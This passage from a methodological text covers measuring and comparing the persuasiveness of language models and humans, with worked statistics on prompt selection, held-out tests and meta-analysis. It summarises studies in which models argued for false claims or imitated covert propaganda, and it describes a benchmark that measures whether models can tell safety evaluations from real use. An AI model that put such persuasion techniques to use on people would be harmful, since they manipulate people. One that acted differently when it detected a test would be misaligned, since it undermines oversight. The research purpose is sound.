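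Human participants are expensive, so researchers may want to use a language model as the listener. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 strategies this way. Each model was prompted to convince a copy of itself of false claims, for example that a writer who worked in Munich had worked in Paris. The table shows how often this succeeded across 1,919 facts, for four of the strategies and for a prompt that named no strategy.

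| Strategy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Falcon 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None named | 29.0% | 44.4% | 68.1% |
| Fluency (easy to take in) | 40.8% | 53.2% | 76.1% |
| Repetition | 26.0% | 55.3% | 73.1% |
| Scarcity | 41.6% | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| Flattery | 20.8% | 34.1% | 65.5% |

The best strategy differed between models. The ranking of strategies also changed with the subject for three of the four models. For the fourth, GPT-4o, fluency came first in all four subject areas.

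These results are weak evidence of which strategy would work on people. Because each model was both persuader and listener, Llama's low score for repetition could mean that it uses repetition poorly as a persuader or resists it well as a listener. Repetition may also work on a language model for a reason that doesn't apply to people, since a model can copy a phrase that appears many times in its input.

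Ju and colleagues also trained the three models to favour strategies that had worked on 3,000 other facts. On the 1,919 test facts, with simulated listeners and no strategy named, success rose by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.6 for Falcon but fell by 3.6 for Qwen.

#### Do simulated listeners agree with people?

Anthropic tried to automate its 2024 study, but the models' persuasiveness scores did not correlate well with human ratings. Anthropic suggested that models may rate their own arguments higher, agree too readily with what they read, or lack the social understanding the task requires.

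The human ratings were also noisy, because only three people rated each argument. Suppose the arguments' true effects have a standard deviation of 0.2 points on the seven-point scale, and individual changes have a standard deviation of about 1 point around those effects. The average of three ratings then has an error variance of 1/3, while the true effects have a variance of only 0.04. Even a perfect predictor of the true effects would correlate with these averages at only √(0.04/0.373), or 0.33. A low correlation therefore doesn't prove that the models were useless, though it gives no reason to trust them.

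Newer evidence is also discouraging. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark replies that changed their mind. The study matched 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts, and asked eight models to play the original poster and judge each reply. The best model, GPT-5.5, had a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.178. Half the replies were successful, so it was right about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

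The models' errors were systematic. They gave less weight than the human posters did to emotional appeals and more to signs of credibility. They also preferred replies that stayed close to the original post, while people preferred replies that brought in something new. The models agreed with each other much more than with people, so averaging several of them would not remove the errors they share. All of them became harder to persuade when Chen, Chen and Li asked them to observe the exchange instead of playing the poster, so the wording of a simulated listener's prompt can change the result too.

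Reddit posters are a demanding comparison because predicting one person's reaction is harder than predicting an average. Also, only about 1 percent of replies were purely emotional. But a screening model that undervalues emotional appeals could still reject every storytelling prompt before any person sees one.

Researchers are trying other kinds of simulation. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) breaks each persuasive message into separate points, updates an explicit network of beliefs and describes the updated beliefs in words. Its human experiments had 171 participants, enough to show that models persuade people but far too few to rank similar prompts. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists how earlier studies checked their simulations against human data. One of those studies compared simulating individual answers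 with asking a model to predict the treatment effect directly. Direct prediction would be a cheaper way to screen prompts.

#### What a weak screen is worth

A screen can still help a little when its scores correlate only weakly with the prompts' true effects. Suppose researchers write 100 prompts whose true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point, and simulated scores correlate at 0.2 with those effects. The eight highest-scoring prompts will be about 0.4 points better than average, before any human testing. If the correlation is zero, the screen doesn't help, and if it is negative, the shortlist will be worse than a random one.

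The safest way to use simulated scores is to screen wordings within each strategy, then send at least one prompt per strategy to human participants. A model's bias against emotional appeals then can't remove storytelling from the study. The simulated scores should never replace the final test.

### What to hold out

Retesting a chosen strategy guards only against chance in whatever is sampled again. Using new participants guards against a result that depended on who happened to take part the first time. Researchers should split participants by account, not by conversation, so that nobody is in both the group used to choose the strategy and the group used to test it.

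Testing the chosen prompt on new people but the same issues can still overstate its advantage on other issues. Suppose a prompt's advantage varies from issue to issue with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the study has only two issues, as Chen, Kalla and Le's American experiments did. In the running example with half the people used to choose the prompt, the winner then has a general advantage of 0.76 points and a further 0.38 points that apply only to those two issues. A test on new people with the same issues would give about 1.14 points and appear to confirm the result, although the advantage on other issues is a third smaller. With hundreds of issues, as in most of the UK conversations, this problem almost disappears.

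If the claim is about strategies and not just the frozen prompt, the test also needs new wordings of each strategy, preferably written by people who haven't seen the winning prompt.

The same reasoning applies to models. No further test on the UK models could have shown that the information prompt would make GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 less persuasive.

### Equal search budgets

A held-out test doesn't make an unequal search fair. In the earlier example, two models were identical, but four prompts were tried on one and 20 on the other. A held-out test would usually still show the second model ahead, because the larger search found it a better prompt.

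The total number of participants matters more than the number of prompts. With half of the running example's people in the selection group, more prompts means fewer people for each:

| Prompts tried | True advantage of the chosen prompt |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 0.82 |
| 12 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.76 |

Two teams with the same number of participants will therefore do about equally well even if one tries twice as many prompts, assuming the prompts are equally good on average. That assumption fails if a team spends a month writing prompts for one model and an afternoon for another, so the budget should also cover writing time and any simulated screening.

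*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) shows how an equal search can work. It measures whether models can tell safety tests and other evaluations from real use. A model reads a transcript and answers questions about whether it came from a test. Earlier research had chosen five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and used them for every model. Li and colleagues instead wrote or adapted 20 questions and, for each model, tried all 21,699 combinations of up to five on a fifth of the transcripts.

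They tested the method on four models, using transcripts that had not been used to choose the questions. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. With questions chosen for each model, the score was 0.91 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.90 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.82 for GPT-5.1. For these models, the old fixed set of questions understated awareness by up to 0.08. For GPT-5.4, the fixed set already gave about 0.82 and choosing new questions hardly changed that, but nobody could have known in advance which models the fixed set would suit.

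The benchmark's main results use the full set of transcripts, apparently including the 20% used for selection, so they may be slightly too high. The exhaustive search was possible because a model can answer all 20 questions about the same transcript. Persuasion researchers can't copy it, because a person whose mind has changed can't start again with another prompt.

### A complete protocol

These procedures fit together. The example below compares two models, each using a prompt chosen for it.

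1. **State the quantity.** Write down whether the study will estimate an average over prompts, the effect of one fixed prompt or the effect of a prompt chosen by a stated search. Here it is the effect of each model's chosen prompt, relative to a control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Decide how refusals count. If the question is what happens to everyone who gets the prompt, they stay in.

2. **Write the candidate prompts.** Each model gets eight. One is the plain prompt, several are common to both models, and the rest can suit a particular model. Include every strategy that matters to the question, and set honest and deceptive prompts apart if the results will be used for different purposes.

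3. **Fix the budget.** Each prompt gets 250 people, which makes 2,000 per model and 4,000 in total. Writing time and simulated screening should also be equal. With a spread of 16 points between individuals and a spread of 1.2 points between prompts, the chosen prompt should be about 1.3 points better than average, out of a possible 1.7.

4. **Fix the selection rule.** For example, pick the prompt with the highest average final rating after adjusting for first ratings, and prefer the plain prompt in a tie. If the study uses adaptive assignment, the rule should also cover batch sizes, minimum group sizes and when to stop.

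5. **Preregister the plan.** The public record should contain the candidate prompts, the selection rule, the sample sizes, the main comparison and the random seed that divides the issues and participants. Otherwise researchers who dislike one division can try another. The plan should also say what happens if a company changes or withdraws a model halfway through.

6. **Choose, freeze and test.** The final test uses new people and new issues. Each model's chosen prompt gets 1,000 people, its plain prompt gets another 1,000, and a shared control group gets 1,000, making 5,000 in total. If a chosen prompt is the plain one, its two groups can be combined. The standard error of each effect, and of the difference between the models' chosen prompts, is about 0.7 points. The study can therefore reliably detect a difference between models of about 2 points, but not one of half a point. If a tournament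 picks human persuaders for comparison, the winners need the same kind of fresh test.

7. **Publish every prompt's result.** The report should give the wording, number of people, average and standard error for all 16 combinations of model and prompt, as well as any prompts dropped after a pilot or a simulated screen. The selection stage has no control group, so these results can appear as gains or losses relative to the plain prompt. If a chosen prompt does worse than the plain one in the final test, that is still the result for that model, and going back to the runner-up would start a new search that needs its own test.

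The example needs 9,000 people. A team that can recruit only 3,000 could compare the models under one common prompt, with 1,000 people per model and 1,000 in the control group. It would answer that narrower question with the same precision, but would learn nothing about what either model can do with a better prompt.

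## Comparing models with human persuaders and combining studies

A claim that a model is "as persuasive as humans" may be based on its average prompt or its best one, and on average human persuaders or the best ones. A headline will usually give only one of these four comparisons, even though all four can be correct at once. Suppose a model moves people 9 points on average across its prompts and 12 points with its best prompt, while human persuaders average 7 points and the best of them reach 11. With an average prompt, the model beats the average human by 2 points and loses to the best humans by 2. With its best prompt, it beats the average human by 5 points and the best humans by 1.

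### Ordinary people and a campaign advertisement

The 2024 study by Anthropic compared an average over prompts with an average over people. Three participants wrote about 250 words for each claim, in any style they liked, and the most persuasive author earned a bonus. The human arguments scored slightly higher than those of Claude 3 Opus, but the difference was not statistically significant. Reporting only Claude's strongest prompt might have put it ahead, but the comparison would have been uneven because the human score still included the weakest writers.

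*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used one fixed prompt instead. Participants took a ten-question quiz while a persuader steered them towards the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were pushing. Participants went along with Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5 percent of the time and with human persuaders 59.9 percent of the time. Claude's lead was about 13 percentage points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each question after that, so a shorter quiz would have produced a larger gap.

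Testing a single prompt measures neither a model's average persuasiveness across prompts nor its maximum. Here, Claude was instructed to be very concise and casual, and to forget punctuation sometimes. Those instructions may have made it more convincing as a chat partner or less convincing as an authority, but a test of one prompt cannot show which. The choice of model also mattered. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 achieved 62.6 percent compliance, against 59.3 percent for humans on the same types of question (p = .073). The human figure came from the first experiment, so this comparison was not randomized.

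In their August experiment, Chen and colleagues compared models with a real campaign advertisement, a 30- to 60-second video. On immigration, the models raised support by 20.3 points with the two prompts combined, and the video raised it by 13.5. Pooling did not change the result of the comparison here, because the models were more persuasive than the video under both the plain prompt (21.0 points) and the information prompt (19.6).

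The human side of this comparison is weaker because it rests on a single video, which differs from a chatbot in format as well as author. In the earlier UK experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a written message from the same model. Dividing the models' effect of 20.3 by 1.41 gives 14.4, so the conversational format alone could account for most of their lead over the video.

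On the minimum wage, a technical fault left the video blank, so Chen and colleagues used a result from one of their earlier studies. The advertisement in that study had an effect of 9.7 points, which fell to 5.9 after they reweighted the participants to resemble the new sample. The models' effect was 13.6 points, so the reweighting nearly doubled their lead, from 3.9 points to 7.7. Switching between the two prompts would have changed the lead by only 0.6 points.

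### Champions, canvassers and tournament winners

The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues come closest to matching a best prompt with the best humans. Their four studies contain 18,978 conversations. The first three measured opinions on British policy issues, with these results in percentage points:

| Human persuaders | Effect against control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
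| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Their coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

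Every model used the information prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues chose it using separate data from the earlier UK experiments, so the winner's curse doesn't inflate the new results. It was the best prompt on average for the older models, but it may not be the best for each of the newer ones. The AI figures also average over several models, so the comparison is between selected humans and a mixture of models using a selected prompt.

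The fourth study also used earlier data to choose both the model and the prompt, then tested them on a new outcome, the amount people donated. The model was Claude Opus 4.6, which had done best in the previous studies. The prompt, based on the earlier petition research, was about the concrete results of a donation. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years raised it by 6.6 pence.

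No study fills all four cells of the grid, but the UK results allow a rough guess at the missing ones. Across the eight UK prompts, the average effect was 82 percent of the information prompt's effect. If that ratio held for the newer models, their 12.9 points would fall to about 10.6 with an average prompt:

| AI's lead over | Random laypeople | Elite debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Information prompt (measured) | 8.2 | 4.6 |
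| Average prompt (estimated) | 5.9 | 2.3 |

AI stays ahead in every cell, but its lead over the debaters falls by half. The estimate could easily be wrong because the information prompt helps some models much more than others.

The human persuaders had no assigned strategy, so their averages pool whatever approaches they chose. In 71 percent of conversations, they reported relying more on stories, values or listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and AI outperformed them by 6.0 points. However, the approaches were not randomly assigned.

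#### The tournament

To find talented laypeople, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a separately preregistered tournament with four elimination rounds. In 9,475 conversations, 1,154 people competed to persuade 2,634 others. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth to the main study, and 87 took part. Only the new conversations they had there count towards the 7.2 points in the table.

Testing the selected laypeople again made a large difference because each had held only about 13 conversations in the tournament. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 16 points, an average over 13 conversations has a standard error of 4.4 points. Suppose competitors' true abilities varied with a standard deviation of 2 points and everyone had 13 conversations. The top tenth would have scored about 8.5 points above the average competitor, but their true advantage would have been only 1.4 points.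 Adding the 8.5 to the random laypeople's 4.7 gives 13.2, so reusing the tournament scores might have led to the conclusion that talented amateurs matched AI.

In the fresh test, the winners did 2.5 points better than random laypeople. Some of this gap probably comes from better conditions, because the winners earned twice the hourly pay, competed for prizes of up to £1,000 and had four days' notice of the task. To separate talent from these advantages, a study would need to give some unselected laypeople the same pay and practice.

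#### Could one person beat the AI?

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each persuader's effect separately, using shrinkage. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, below the AI average of 13.9.

Shrinkage makes that result less impressive than it sounds. The researchers' pooled estimate of the spread in true ability within a group was 0.7 points. Each elite debater had about 18 conversations, which gives a standard error of about 3.8 points. With those values, shrinkage keeps only about 3 percent of a debater's distance from the group average, so a debater who scored 10 points above the average would end up about a third of a point above it.

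Without shrinkage, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's in a one-sided test at the 5 percent level. If everyone had been exactly as good as the AI, about 16 would have been significantly above it by chance. This is strong evidence that people better than the AI are rare, but it can't rule out an exception, because the test had less than a 40 percent chance of detecting a debater who was truly 5 points better.

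*This House Debates AI* (2026) shows that how a model compares with humans depends on which humans are chosen, even within one experiment. Llama 3.1 405B faced 20 experienced debaters in 100 debates, each judged by five people. It won 51.2 percent of the time, so it was about as good as its average opponent. On average performance score, it ranked sixth of 21, behind five humans. Each human had only about five debates, so some of those who ranked above the model may have been lucky. The ranking is also based on judges' scores, which are not the same as changes in opinion.

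#### Changing the rules

An extra instruction can matter as much as the choice of opponent. In one condition, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages of human length and wait about 92 seconds before sending them. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero (interval −1.7 to 1.6), and it went from about 37 checkable claims per conversation to 12.

The models followed the length instruction only loosely, so the researchers adjusted it daily. If a share p of the sample is complete and its messages average M words, the remaining messages must average

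(E − pM) / (1 − p)

words to reach an overall average of E. With a target of 51 words and an average of 60 over the first 40 percent of the sample, the next prompt would ask for 45. This kept the overall length close to the debaters' average, but it also means that the "constrained" condition used several prompts and not one.

AI's advantage was also much smaller when participants answered again five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect was then 1.9 points and the human persuaders' was 0.4.

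### Letting people choose the best AI message

A campaign could have a model write several messages and send only the best. Whether this gives a fair estimate of persuasiveness depends on how the campaign chooses the message and which people it tests the chosen message on.

In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025), 300 people each read five of 50 GPT-3 messages supporting a smoking ban and picked the one they thought most persuasive. Other participants then read the chosen messages. A second experiment used the same procedure for an assault weapons ban. Across both experiments, the chosen messages moved people 0.94 points further than unselected ones, with an interval from −0.01 to 1.88.

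That estimate is free of the winner's curse because the pickers never saw how readers responded. It suggests that people can sometimes recognise a persuasive message. If the messages' true effects varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, always picking the best of five would gain 2.3 points on average, so these pickers would have captured about 40 percent of the possible gain.

Bai and colleagues also had 50 people write messages and offered $100 for the most persuasive one. Unselected AI messages did about as well as the human messages. AI messages chosen as the best of five scored higher than the human messages by 1.68 points on smoking (p = .089) and 0.01 on guns. Nobody screened the human messages in the same way, and doing so might have helped them just as much.

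Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, made their choice partly based on the results. They took six articles from real covert propaganda campaigns and had GPT-3 write three articles on each topic, first with excerpts from the originals in the prompt and then with an edited prompt in better English. The table shows how many of their American respondents agreed with an article's main claim.

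| What people read | Agreed |
|---|---|
| No article on the topic | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| All GPT-3 articles | 43.5% |
| Only those that made the intended claim | 45.6% |
| All articles from the edited prompt | 46.4% |
| Best of three per topic, edited prompt | 52.7% |

For the fourth row, someone read the 18 articles and, without using the survey answers, removed two that did not make the intended point. For the last row, Goldstein and colleagues picked the article with the highest agreement on each topic and reported the same respondents' agreement with it, which produces a winner's curse.

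The bias is probably small in this case. If readers were spread evenly over the original and the six GPT-3 articles on each topic, each article had about 390 readers and a standard error of about 2.5 points. The best of three equally good articles would look 2.1 points better than it was. The actual gain from picking was 6.3 points, which implies that the articles really differed a lot. Under the normal model used earlier, only about 0.7 points of that gain would be luck. The larger problem is the practical one that a propagandist would need hundreds of readers per article to find the most persuasive ones, and the results of Bai and colleagues suggest that picking by eye would achieve much less.

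### Several prompts from one study

Researchers who combine studies in a meta-analysis must decide how to handle a study that reports results for several prompts. Entering each prompt as a separate result has two drawbacks. It gives more weight to studies that tested more prompts, and it treats results as independent when they share a comparison group.

Suppose a study has four prompts and one human group, with 250 people in each and a spread of 16 points. The difference between any one prompt and the humans has a standard error of 1.43 points. Treating the four differences as independent gives their average a standard error of 1.43/√4, or 0.72. The correct figure is

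√(16²/1,000 + 16²/250) = 1.13,

because averaging over prompts does nothing to reduce the error in the human group. There are several ways to avoid this mistake.

Averaging each study's results across prompt strategies before combining studies gives one result per study, with the correct standard error. This is simple and works well if the question is about average prompts, but it discards the differences between strategies.

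**Taking one prompt per study** means that no comparison group is counted more than once, but the result then depends heavily on how the prompt is chosen. Always taking the plain prompt is reasonable if most studies have one. Taking the strongest prompt tends to overestimate the effect in every study (the winner's curse), and adding more studies won't remove that bias.

The multilevel model described earlier can include a level for studies as well as one for prompts. Suppose study X finds that AI leads humans by 4 points under each of four prompts, while studies Y and Z each test one prompt and find a lead of 1 point. Counting every prompt equally gives an average lead of 3 points, and counting every study equally gives 2. If true effects vary as much between studies as between prompts, and sampling error is negligible, a multilevel model weights X at 0.8 and the others at 0.5 each, for an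 average of 2.3. When a study compares several prompts with the same human group, analysts can account for this by entering the correlation between the prompts' sampling errors, which is 0.5 when all groups are the same size.

**Robust variance estimation** calculates the standard error from how much results vary between studies, so it remains valid even if the assumed correlation within studies is wrong. It needs a fair number of studies. With fewer than ten, it requires small-sample corrections and can still be unreliable. Like the multilevel model, it corrects the uncertainty estimate but not bias from the choice of prompts.

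### A meta-analysis of seven studies

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined 12 comparisons of AI with humans from seven studies. They measured each difference in standard deviations using Hedges' g, which corrects for small samples. The average difference was 0.02 in AI's favour, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On a scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, 0.02 is half a point.

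They allowed one result per experiment and treated all 12 as independent, although five of the studies supplied two each. Some pairs have little overlap, such as the two from Bai and colleagues, which come from separate experiments with different participants. Their results may still be similar because the same team designed both experiments. Another pair comes from one study of debates with GPT-4, in which the model either had or lacked personal information about its opponent. If both results used the same human comparison group, their errors are correlated too.

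Allowing for this would probably not change the conclusion that there is no clear average difference. With only seven independent studies, a more cautious interval would extend about 2.45 standard errors on each side of the estimate instead of 1.96. Even with the same standard error, the interval would widen to about −0.07 to 0.11.

The choice of results could matter more. When choosing among outcomes, Hölbling and colleagues prefer those closest to real changes in belief or behaviour, but they give no rule for choosing among prompts or selected messages. In the propaganda study, AI trails the original articles by 3.9 percentage points when all the GPT-3 articles are included, and leads by 5.3 points when only the best are. In standard deviations, the difference changes from about −0.08 to 0.11. Because the study has about a tenth of the total weight, this choice alone could move the overall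 average from 0.02 to 0.04.

Selecting the strongest prompt in every study would distort the average far more. If every study had tested four equally good prompts on 250 people each, picking the best would add about 0.065 to each result by chance, raising the average from 0.02 to almost 0.09.

Converting results to a common scale also requires choosing which standard deviation to divide by. Claude's 7.6-point lead in the quiz study is 0.16 standard deviations when using the spread of individual answers, each scored as yes or no. It is 0.38 when using the spread of participants' average compliance, which is smaller because each average covers ten questions.

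The average also mixes different kinds of human opponent, so its comparisons between models are hard to interpret. Claude did worse than GPT-4 in a combined analysis of model, format and topic, but it may have looked weaker because it faced stronger opponents. One of the three Claude results came from the quiz with paid persuaders, and the other two from an earlier study by Chen, Kalla and colleagues that used campaign advertisements as the benchmark. Hölbling and colleagues warn that the combined analysis may fit noise, since it estimates six coefficients from 12 results.

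Their search ended in May 2025, before the experiments with debaters and canvassers. Adding those experiments would raise the same problem, this time because the first one compared three groups of humans with the same AI conversations. The AI's leads of 8.2, 5.6 and 4.6 points over these groups are therefore not independent, and a meta-analyst who uses only one of them must choose which group to compare the AI with.
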